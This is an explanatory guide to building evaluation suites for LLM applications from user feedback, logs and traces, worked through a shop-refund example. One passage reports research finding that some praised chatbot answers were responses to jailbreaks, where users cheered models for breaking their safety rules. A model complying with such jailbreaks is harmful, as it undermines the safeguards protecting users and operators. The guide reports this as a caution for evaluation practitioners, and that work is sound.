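# Turning production user feedback into evaluation datasets for LLM applications

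## What is an evaluation dataset built from user feedback?

An evaluation dataset built from user feedback is a collection of tests that developers write from problems users have had with a large language model (LLM) application. For example, when a customer complains that a company's chatbot gave a wrong answer, the developers look up the conversation, save the question and the information the chatbot had at that moment, and write down what a correct answer must contain. They rerun the test whenever they change the chatbot. Practitioners usually shorten "evaluation" to "eval".

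### Why LLM applications are hard to test

An LLM application consists of a language model, its prompts (the instructions developers send to the model with each request), the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the interface users see. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scaffold" for the software around the model, which carries out the actions the model proposes and feeds the results back. The paper lists the places where a change can alter the product's behaviour, including the model, the prompts, the text generation settings, the ordinary program logic and the external tools.

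Suppose a customer tells a shop's support assistant that an order arrived 45 days ago and asks for a refund. The shop's limit is 30 days, but the assistant says a refund is possible because customers have 60 days. The model read its source correctly, but the search step had fetched last year's policy page, which gave a 60-day limit. The customer posts the parcel back and the shop refuses it. Developers who tested the model alone, with the current policy page as input, would find nothing wrong.

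Two properties of LLM applications make such faults harder to catch than ordinary bugs. One is that the same input can give different outputs. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text (a token) and then usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the program always take the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which an open model received the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

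The answers vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many requests the machine handles together, which depends on what other users are doing. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to fix the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but in a speed test on a smaller model the rewritten version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Most of this variation is harmless rewording, but it can matter more for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of reasoning and change the accuracy of the result.

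The other property is that an edit meant to improve one behaviour can damage another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, measured this on two small open models with 30 test cases for each of three tasks. Adding some generic rules to the prompt raised one model's score on extracting data in a strict format from 4 to 22 of 30. But its score on answering from supplied documents, with citations, fell from 26 to 9. The other model's score on the document task rose from 19 to 22. The experiment was small, and Commey ran each case once and checked the document answers only for citation marks and expected words. It shows that such trade-offs occur and that their direction is hard to guess, but not how common they are.

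Larger products have the same trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to its programming assistant's prompt in April 2026. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Engineers had found no problem in weeks of internal testing. Users were by then reporting worse results, for this and two unrelated reasons, so the engineers ran a broader set of tests, deleting prompt lines one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop on two models. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it and credited the users who had sent in specific, reproducible examples.

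### Test cases, graders and suites

A test case is one input, its surrounding state and a stated criterion for success. In the refund example, the input is the customer's question, and the state includes the delivery date and the shop's documents, with the outdated page still among them. People tend to leave out the state, but this test is useless without it, because the system would probably answer the same question correctly if the outdated page were gone.

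Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, calls each attempt at a test case a trial and recommends several trials per case because outputs vary. An assistant that gets a case right 75% of the time gets it right three times in a row 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The second figure is often more relevant for a product that customers rely on.

A trace is the complete record of one interaction: the inputs, the retrieved text, the tool calls, the outputs and the versions in use. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, a travel assistant can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

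The grader is whatever decides if an output passes. It may be a few lines of code, a person, or another language model, called an LLM judge. Code is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but a check that only searches the refund answer for "30 days" would pass a reply that quotes the limit but still grants the refund.

An evaluation suite is a collection of test cases that developers run and score together. A regression suite tests things the product already does, so nearly all its cases should pass, and a drop in the pass rate is a warning. A capability suite tests things the product can't yet do reliably, so it should start with a low pass rate, which gives the team something to work towards. If the shop wanted its assistant to change delivery addresses, the first tests for that would form a capability suite. Once the assistant handled them dependably, the team would move them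 into the regression suite. The video-editing company Descript, one of Anthropic's examples, regularly runs the two suites separately. If they were combined, a fall in the score from 80% to 78% might mean that an old feature broke or that an unfinished one did slightly worse. Muse and colleagues caution that even in a regression suite, one failed case is weak evidence of a fault, because a new version can be better overall and still miss something the old one got right.

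Offline evaluation runs a suite on stored cases without involving live users, and developers can repeat it on every change. Online evaluation measures a version on live users, for instance in an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. An A/B test measures what users do, but it takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and covers only versions the team is willing to show customers.

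### The loop, followed through one complaint

The refund complaint travels through the whole process like this:

1. Collect. The customer gives the conversation a thumbs-down and writes an angry comment. That is explicit feedback. The shop also watches for implicit feedback, such as customers who ask the same question again in other words or give up halfway.
2. Log. The system has already stored the trace, including which policy page the search step returned.
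3. Find failures. An engineer reads the trace and spots the old page. A search through other conversations turns up two more answers that relied on expired pages, and the engineer groups all three under one failure category, a named kind of error: "outdated policy document".
4. Write tests. The customer's question, the delivery date and both versions of the page go into a test case. To pass, the answer must decline the refund and give the 30-day limit.
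5. Grade. The engineer runs the case five times against the current version. It fails every time, which confirms that the test reproduces the fault.
6. Compare versions. The engineer changes the search step to ignore last year's pages and runs the old and new versions on the full suite. The refund case now passes. An older case about warranties starts to fail, because goods bought last year still fall under last year's warranty terms. The engineer narrows the change to the returns policy and runs everything again.
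7. Release. A tenth of customers get the new version first, while the shop counts refund disputes in both groups.
8. Collect again. The next complaint concerns an item from an outside seller with its own returns policy, a situation no test covers.

Logging is second in the list, but it must be running before the complaint arrives. If a shop turns it on afterwards, it can't find out which page the assistant used for the answer the customer complained about.

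The sixth step separates this loop from ordinary bug fixing. Without the warranty case in the suite, the shop would have fixed one answer, broken another, and found out from a customer complaint. The suite also has to run when nobody has changed the code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite that includes previously observed failures and runs automatically after a new model version, a change to prompts or search ranking, or a major update to the documents. Under that rule, a major revision of the shop's policy pages would trigger the refund test.

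Published versions of the loop differ in their number of stages. Commey's has four: define, test, diagnose and fix. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* has five, beginning with a dataset that developers can assemble from stored traces, handwritten cases or synthesized scenarios. Companies are also automating parts of the loop. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) takes five traces from a financial-analysis assistant, adds comments from people and a model, generates tests from those comments, and passes a ranked list of changes to a coding agent. The company and its data are fictional, so the demonstration shows how the steps connect but provides little evidence about whether the loop helps real users.

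### Where the practice comes from

Programmers were turning bug reports into tests long before language models. The developers of the database engine SQLite don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added test cases that would expose it. Over the years, this has given them thousands of tests that help stop old bugs from coming back. Developers of LLM applications can follow the same practice, but their results are less conclusive because a test may pass on one run and fail on the next.

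The other precursor is research on dialogue systems that learn after release. In 2018 Hashimoto and Sassano used people's replies to a deployed virtual assistant to detect its mistakes, but did not correct them. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "self-feeding" chatbot that also collected corrections. After each reply from a person, the chatbot estimated how satisfied they were. If the score was high, it saved the reply as an example to imitate, and if the score was low, it apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and saved the answer. The researchers then retrained it on the saved replies and answers.

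Accuracy was the share of times the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 candidates. When the chatbot started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, the added material raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000, the gain was only 1.6 points. Adding 20,000 answers to the question about what the chatbot should have said helped about as much as adding 60,000 saved replies. The human's reaction was also a much better sign of a mistake than the model's own uncertainty, with an F1 score (which combines missed mistakes and false alarms) of 0.84 against 0.56. Customers with a parcel to return may be less forthcoming than these paid crowdworkers, who were told to chat.

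Hancock and colleagues use the feedback to train the model. A team building an evaluation dataset keeps the feedback out of training and uses it to measure the model instead. A team can do both, but it needs different examples for each, because a model can score well on questions it was trained on and still do poorly on new ones.

### How it differs from benchmarks and invented tests

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* distinguishes tests of one's own application from industry benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which compare models in isolation. A benchmark can help an online shop choose a model, but it doesn't test whether the shop's search index still contains last year's returns page.

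Invented inputs, which developers write themselves or generate with a model, are closer to the product. They are the only option before launch, and they can cover dangerous requests that no user has yet made. Their weakness is that people who invent a refund question tend to supply a clear question and the right policy page. Commey generated part of the test suites from templates and says such cases don't replace samples from real use. OpenAI recommends mixing sources, including production data, and lists datasets that don't match real traffic as a common mistake.

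A team needs only a modest amount of real material to start. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, looking first in the bug tracker and the support queue. Rechat, a company described in hamel.dev's *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, has hundreds of small automated tests and updates them as users trigger new failures.

Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain why something failed. A test suite built from complaints therefore checks for known faults, and its pass rate is a poor estimate of how many customers get good answers. The shop's assistant could pass all 50 of its tests and still mislead every customer who asks about an outside seller.

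## What do users' reactions reveal, and what do they miss?

Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a support ticket, and implicit feedback, such as a repeated question, can both help developers find faults. But only a minority of users react visibly, and their reactions show what they thought of the answer at the time, which may have little to do with whether it was correct.

In the refund example, the assistant wrongly told the customer that a refund was possible. If the shop had asked for a rating right then, the customer would probably have clicked thumbs-up, because the answer was welcome. The customer complained only after the shop refused the parcel.

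### Ratings, comments and tickets

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's interface in May 2023, which had most of the usual tools for explicit feedback. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking either opened a text box with a few checkboxes about the answer's helpfulness, truth and safety. Users who asked for a second answer could mark it as better, worse or the same as the first. Anthropic's and Google's chatbots had similar features.

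Each step from a thumbs-down to a ticked box to a written comment takes the user more effort and gives developers more information. A thumbs-down shows that something displeased the user, a ticked box shows roughly what it was, and a comment may give the right answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about these features, but the survey can't show how common such feedback is because the researchers sought out people who had given some.

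Over three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The survey doesn't support the conclusion that young men do most of the rating, because it may simply reflect who was using ChatGPT at the time. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated from first names that about 80% of active users in the first few months after launch were men. By June 2025 the share of users with typically masculine names had fallen to 48%.

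Bug reports and support tickets reach the team outside the chat, often days later. The delay is useful because by then the customer knows what the answer led to. A ticket was the refund customer's first chance to report the mistake. Tickets take more effort than clicks, so customers tend to file them for serious problems. They often arrive without the conversation that caused them.

Published figures on how often users rate responses vary by product. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 regular users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant inside Google's internal code editor, over nine weeks in spring 2025. In about 6,300 conversations, users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and these ratings fell in 2% of the conversations. The researchers attribute the low rate to users' reluctance to interrupt their work.

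Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot opened to the public in 2022, collected far more. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 19% of conversations contained one, and users rated 4.8% of the bot's messages. These numbers cover only people who had agreed to share their conversations for research, who may be unusually willing to help. Because the rates differ so much for the same chatbot, a quoted rating rate means little unless it specifies whether it counts users, conversations or messages.

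The quality of written feedback is a separate problem. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies four barriers to giving chatbots useful feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. The refund customer, for example, could not easily verify the 60-day limit and may not have known that the system ran a search, let alone that it fetched the wrong page. In a second study, people gave better feedback when the system helped them past these barriers. So a team that receives only comments like "bad answer" could get more useful feedback by changing how it asks.

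### Why the share of thumbs-up is a poor measure of quality

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between products. For Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Chatterji et al. and Nam et al. instead had a language model classify the tone of the user's next message.

| Product and period | Signal | Positive reactions per negative one | Source |
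| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Thumbs | 1.2 | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* |
| Claude, October 2024 | Thumbs | 3.1 | *Who's in Charge?* |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Tone of next message | more than 4 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Cider Chat, spring 2025 | Tone of next message | about 0.14 (one to seven) | Nam and colleagues |

Part of the gap comes from what people use the products for, so it isn't a reliable ranking of them. Within ChatGPT, the ratio was above 7 for small talk and personal reflection, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Google's assistant does only technical work. Programmers also have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, but users don't need to thank the assistant for a good one.

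The classification is also shaky. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the ChatGPT study's method, reports that the people who checked the satisfaction classifier hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.13. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement.

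Thumbs ratings can mislead even when they are recorded perfectly, because satisfied and dissatisfied customers don't click equally often. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 8,300 of them are good. If 1% of satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied customers click thumbs-down, the shop receives 83 thumbs-up and 170 thumbs-down. Its dashboard then shows 33% approval, although 83% of the answers were good.

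*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports a real deployment with almost these numbers, 34% by a plain average of the ratings and an estimated 83% after correction. The case comes from one of their earlier publications.

A correction developed at Cisco begins by grouping conversations by topic. Customers may rate refund answers much more often than answers about opening hours. Suppose refunds make up 10% of conversations and half of those answers are good, while opening hours make up the other 90% and 95% of those answers are good. If each topic supplies half of the ratings, the plain average is 72.5%. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 95% = 90.5%.

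This works only if, within a topic, happy and unhappy customers are equally likely to click. Usually they aren't, so Morandi and Viswanathan also model the gap in click rates. The counts alone can't determine that gap, so the analyst has to add an outside assumption. For example, the shop's 83 thumbs-up and 170 thumbs-down would fit a product with only 33% good answers just as well, if all its customers clicked 2.5% of the time.

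Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways to estimate quality from simulated user feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points when it used rough assumptions about how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Without those assumptions, it was off by 22 to 33 points, little better than the plain average.

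They hold that any operator can learn both facts from its own feedback channel, but that seems doubtful for the second. The shop's channel shows two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, but it doesn't show that unhappy customers are ten times as likely to click. To learn that, the shop would have to get someone to grade a random sample of all conversations, including the ones nobody rated.

A team can find test cases in unrepresentative feedback, because a thumbs-down from an atypical customer can still point to a conversation worth reading. The feedback becomes misleading when the team treats the share of thumbs-down as the share of bad answers, or assumes that the topic with the most ratings has the most problems.

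### Reactions in the conversation itself

Developers of code-completion tools have long measured how often users accept suggestions. Chat has no equivalent, since people often read an answer without accepting anything. Retention, or whether users come back, can be measured for any product, but only later, and it doesn't show why users stayed or left. Edits to a draft are more specific because they show what the user wanted changed, though some only reflect a change of mind.

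The most informative implicit signals in chat are in users' messages. Microsoft has made the same point about its web Copilot, where people give feedback through their messages as well as through clicks and ratings.

Nam and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to rate the user's tone in each message after the first on a five-point scale. They treated a frustrated or pleased tone as feedback on the previous answer. About 8% of turns had this kind of feedback, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Around 7% were negative and 1% positive. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so for any message rated negative, the researchers used a second prompt to separate the user's own words from the pasted text, and the model scored only the user's words.

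The labels matched the judgment of two researchers in 75% of sampled messages, and in 85% of those the researchers considered negative. Unhappy conversations were longer, at about ten turns compared with four for neutral ones. Users whose tone was more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four (correlation 0.15).

About a third of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no reaction to classify. Those users may have got what they needed or given up. Nam and colleagues also point out that users can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand and pleased with one that is subtly wrong, a limit that applies to every signal of this kind.

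Tone is only a rough guide to what went wrong. Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend proposed a finer scheme in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), and later studies have adopted it. It has four kinds of negative reaction and one positive. Here it is with messages the refund customer might have sent:

| Type | Example | What a developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
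| Rephrasing | "I mean the order from 45 days ago. Can I send it back?" | The answer missed the question, but the reason is a guess |
| Correction | "No, your website gives 30 days, not 60." | The fault and the right answer, if the customer is right |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong." | There is a fault somewhere in the answer |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? Does that cover sale items?" | The user has doubts or needs a missing detail |
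| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | The user liked the answer, which here was wrong |

Researchers don't agree on whether to call these reactions explicit or implicit. "That's wrong" is a deliberate remark about quality, so it is explicit feedback even though nobody asked for it. Rephrasing is implicit, because the user only wants an answer. Some papers call all five types implicit, because the user didn't click a rating.

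### Can a program find these reactions?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people compare anonymous models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. At later turns, more than half of user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. The true share for LMSYS is probably lower, because the researchers reused conversations in which earlier annotators had found feedback.

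Two researchers labelled the same conversations, about half of the total. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 when they also had to pick the kind of negative feedback. People can mostly agree on which messages are complaints, and somewhat less on the kind of complaint.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse. Given the whole conversation and some worked examples, it found 35.9% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Its accuracy was 41.6%, while flagging every message would have scored 67%, because about two thirds of the messages contained feedback. The task was easier when the model saw only a question, an answer and the reaction, and it found 69.2% of the feedback messages.

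These figures are approximate. Liu and colleagues also report 55.4% accuracy for sorting messages into positive, negative and neither, but a model can't score higher on that harder task than on the simpler one if both scores come from the same predictions. Better models have appeared since, but a team using one would still have to label some conversations by hand to find out how many complaints it misses.

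Praise can be a misleading sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues scored the questions that came before praise with a tool that rates abusive language, and found them slightly more toxic than random questions in both collections. In LMSYS, they also had the lowest quality, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for random questions. The researchers read these questions and found that many were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Users praised the model when it complied, to encourage it to go further. A team that saved every praised answer as an example of good work would have included some of these responses to jailbreaks.

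In WildChat, by contrast, the questions that led to praise scored highest, at 0.33 against 0.31 for random ones. The datasets differ partly because many LMSYS users came to test models, while WildChat users mostly came with real tasks. A shop's customers probably resemble WildChat's users, but someone still needs to read the praised answers before treating the praise as proof that they were right.

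### Faults that affect everyone and one person's wishes

Some complaints reflect the user's preferences rather than a fault in the answer. In an example from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The remark looks like a correction, but the recipe wasn't wrong. A test that required every pasta recipe to be vegan would fail answers that are good for most people.

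*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether negative remarks from real English conversations were general, meaning that acting on them would improve the answer for others who asked the same question. Remarks about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials counted as general, while wishes about tone or length and details of the user's own situation did not. The model judged 47.9% of the remarks to be general. A person reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

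Roughly half of the negative reactions in these conversations would make bad tests if a team copied them directly. The share will differ for other products, because people ask a general chatbot for all sorts of things, while a shop's customers mostly ask about orders and policies.

Whether a complaint reflects a fault or a personal preference also depends on the information the product had. If the person had mentioned being vegan two messages earlier, a recipe with bacon would be a fault that would affect anyone who had said the same. Similarly, the delivery date in the refund test belongs to one customer, but it is part of the test's stored state, and every customer with a parcel that old should get the same answer. A personal preference can also become a general product issue if enough people share it, as when hundreds of customers ask for shorter answers.

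### Does the content of a complaint help?

A complaint can mark an answer as bad, and it may also contain information that a model wouldn't have worked out alone. Liu et al. and Don-Yehiya et al. both tested this and reached different conclusions.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original models, to replace answers that had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one new answer from the original question alone, and another when it was also given the old answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, then compared the two. On the LMSYS conversations, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. On WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%.

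They then trained two small open models on the new answers and tested them on two sets of questions. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions scored out of 10, a Vicuna model trained on the WildChat answers scored 6.86 if those answers used the complaints and 6.38 if they didn't. On WildBench, whose questions are harder and about five times as long, Vicuna scored lower with the complaints (23.4) than without them (28.0). The second model, Mistral, had a larger drop on WildBench, from 51.7 without the complaints to 31.8 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make its answers worse when the instructions are already detailed.

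The pasta recipe helps explain the drop from 48% to 19%. If the complaint is "make it vegan", an answer that follows it will look worse to anyone who sees only the request for pasta. A low score can mean that the complaint reflected a personal preference, that the new answer was bad, or that the reward model scored a better answer too low.

To separate these possibilities, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They took 500 difficult user questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version swapped cause and effect, one removed a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database lost the words that limited it to inactive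 accounts, so it would delete every account. People checked 64 of the flawed answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong.

The same model wrote a short, casual user complaint about each flaw. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller open model Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair each answer, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, checked each repair against the known correction. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 real complaints that had passed the test for general relevance.

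| Answers to repair | Model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The paper reports inconsistent figures for the small model on planted errors. Its text gives the figures above, while its detailed tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The gain is more than 30 points either way.

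Vaguer complaints helped less. When a complaint identified the problem but not the solution, the larger model's fix rate was about 6 points higher than with no complaint, and the smaller model's was about 17 points higher. A bare "wrong" raised the rates by about 3 and 10 points, respectively. A thumbs-down without a comment carries no more information than a bare "wrong".

### Why automatic judges missed the improvement

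Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the LLM judge, a more common kind of question, which of two repaired answers is better, this time without showing it the complaint or the correction. They looked at the pairs in which only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the error, so the right choice was clear. On planted errors, the judge picked the fixed answer in 54.6% of 205 pairs when the larger model wrote the repairs, and in 80.9% of 574 pairs when the smaller model did. On real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%, and the judge chose the unfixed answer in 62.8% of the larger model's pairs.

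The judge could detect the errors when the two texts were otherwise almost identical. It chose the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of damage. Two separate rewrites differ in many ways, and the ones written without a complaint contained more stylistic improvements. The judge seems to have favored them for their style and missed their errors.

A second explanation is that models tend to miss the same errors when judging as when writing. The researchers tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's repairs. Gemini chose the right answer 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without help, but only 72.2% of the time on errors it had needed a complaint to fix. This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing result, because they also used models to score the answers.

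The data from real conversations is the weak point. People and the automatic check agreed well on which answers were fixed when the errors were planted (kappa 0.81), but much less for real conversations (kappa 0.24 on 63 answers). If the person and the check each counted 60% of those 63 answers as fixed, they would have agreed on about 64% of them, compared with 52% by chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the check only an approximation for real conversations, because a user who writes "that's wrong" hasn't supplied a right answer to check against.

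This affects more than the repair rates, because the same check decided which real pairs had a clear right choice. Some of the judge's apparent errors, including those behind the 34%, may therefore have been errors in the check. The check also asked whether an answer had addressed the complaint, and an answer written with the complaint in view tends to do that even when the user was mistaken. The planted errors avoid this problem, but the complaints about them were always correct, whereas real complaints are sometimes wrong. Gemini models did most of the damaging, repairing and judging. The researchers spot-checked several steps but report no spot-check of the first, in which a Qwen model picked out the complaints from real conversations.

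Together, the two papers show that complaints often contain information a model would not have found alone, and that a judge without that information can easily miss a real repair. They do not show that learning from complaints makes a model better in general, since Liu and colleagues found losses on the harder questions and Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. Neither group turned complaints into an evaluation suite, but their results are relevant to writing one, because the automatic check agreed with people when it had the specific correction to look for. A shop that asks a judge which of two refund answers is better may get the more polished one, but the judge can check whether an answer gives the 30-day limit and declines the refund. Customers rarely supply that criterion, so someone at the shop has to read the conversation and work it out.

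## What must be logged, and what may be kept?

Someone at the shop needs the trace to see everything that went into the refund answer and work out what it should have contained. The shop also needs the trace to turn the complaint into a test, because it has to recreate the same conditions and run the assistant again. But a trace detailed enough for a rerun also holds a customer's name, orders and messages, so the shop needs a lawful reason to keep it and a way to delete it.

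### The log record for the refund complaint

The customer wrote to the assistant on 14 October 2026 about an order that had arrived on 30 August, 45 days earlier. The shop refused the parcel, and the complaint came in on 23 October. This is the trace, with the effect of leaving out each field:

| Field | Value in the refund trace | If the field is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace ID and response ID | `t-8841`, `r-3` | Staff can't tell which answer the complaint is about |
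| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:12 | A rerun uses today's date, and the order is no longer 45 days old |
| Application and prompt versions | Release 212; system prompt 37, with its full text | A rerun tests the current prompt, which may behave differently |
| Model | The name the shop requested and the dated version that answered | The provider may since have moved the same name to a newer model |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, limit of 500 tokens | Answers may vary more or less than they did for the customer |
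| Message history | Every message in the conversation, in order | A follow-up such as "and if I opened it?" makes no sense |
| Search query and results | "refund time limit"; page `returns-2025`, its relevance score and its text, with the 60-day limit | The search step may now fetch the right page, and the fault vanishes |
| Tool calls and results | `get_order` with the order number; arrived 30 August, seller: the shop | A rerun queries the live order system, where the record may have changed |
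| Outside state | Both years' policy pages in the search index; customer not in an A/B test | The shop can't test a repair to the search step |
| Output | The full answer, and the reason the model stopped writing | Nobody can compare the old answer with a new one |
| Feedback | Thumbs-down and ticket, 23 October: "You told me 60 days, then refused my parcel" | Nobody knows there is anything to look for |

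In this case, the log must let the shop recover the text of the retrieved page. Otherwise, once a colleague deletes last year's page, the shop can't reproduce the answer, and the complaint looks like a misunderstanding. Logging the page's ID alone is not enough, because someone may have put new text under the same ID. The shop has to store the text itself or a version number that always leads to the same text.

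A missing timestamp can hide the fault in a way that is harder to notice. If a rerun uses the current date, then from 30 October onwards the order will have arrived more than 60 days ago. The assistant may then decline the refund while still reading the outdated page, and the test will pass for the wrong reason. Other faults depend on how much time has passed in a session, such as a Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions that had sat idle.

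Losing the temperature setting would matter little here, because a model that reads the wrong page will give the wrong limit at almost any setting. The setting would matter more if the model had the right page but misread it in one answer out of ten. The team can't know in advance which kind of fault a customer will report, so it has to log all the fields for every conversation.

### Why logs should match the running program

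Wilinski and Balocco (2025), in *Turning Fails into Features*, describe how Zapier, a company that sells automation software, tests its AI agents. They advise recording tool calls, tool errors and the processing steps before and after each model call, in the same shape the data has while the program runs. The order lookup in the refund example returns a small structured record:

```
{"tool": "get_order",
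 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1043"},
 "result": {"arrived": "2026-08-30", "seller": "shop"}}
```

If the log keeps the order record as it is, a test program can load it and pass it to the same code that handled the original conversation. With only a sentence such as "order arrived 30 August", an engineer would have to rebuild the record by hand and might leave out the seller, which determines whose returns policy applies. Wilinski and Balocco recommend a one-click way to turn any interesting trace into a test, which is only practical when the log keeps the original records.

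Recorded results also make reruns safe. If the assistant can issue refunds or send emails, running a test against the live tools would refund the customer again or email them twice. So the test program intercepts each tool call, finds the recorded call with the same name and arguments, and returns the stored result. It should also return recorded errors, because an assistant may misbehave only after a lookup has failed.

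This method fails when a new version of the assistant takes different steps from the old one. If it calls a tool that the old version never used, the log has no result to return. Zapier therefore uses recorded results for tests of a single step. For tests of a whole run, it builds a synthetic copy of the user's environment and runs the agent there, since Wilinski and Balocco think simulated tools would not reflect reality. Those tests are harder to set up and can take up to an hour.

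Replaying recorded data can also bypass the part that needs repair. The shop fixed the refund fault by changing its search step, but a test that always gives the model the stored 60-day page would keep failing because it skips that step. The stored page is useful for reproducing the customer's answer. To check the repair, the test has to run the real search over a saved copy of the index that contains both years' pages.

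OpenAI researchers had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed past conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Most of the work used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but one part used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. For those sessions, they couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another model simulated the tool results.

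A third model then saw a real ending and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra material. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had the original session's tool results, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The test covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so a team without such logs would probably do worse.

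### Tying the complaint to the answer

To trace feedback to a fault, the log has to link it to the exact output. A conversation ID isn't enough, because a conversation may contain several answers, and the customer may have regenerated one of them.

*How to set up a user feedback loop for your application*, from the documentation of the logging tool Langfuse, shows the usual mechanism. The server sends the trace ID to the browser along with the answer. When the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the browser sends back the trace ID, the name of the signal and a value of 1 or 0. The rating also gets a fixed ID, so a user who changes their mind updates the old rating instead of adding a second one. When a user edits a draft before sending it, the program can store the edit as a comment on the draft's trace.

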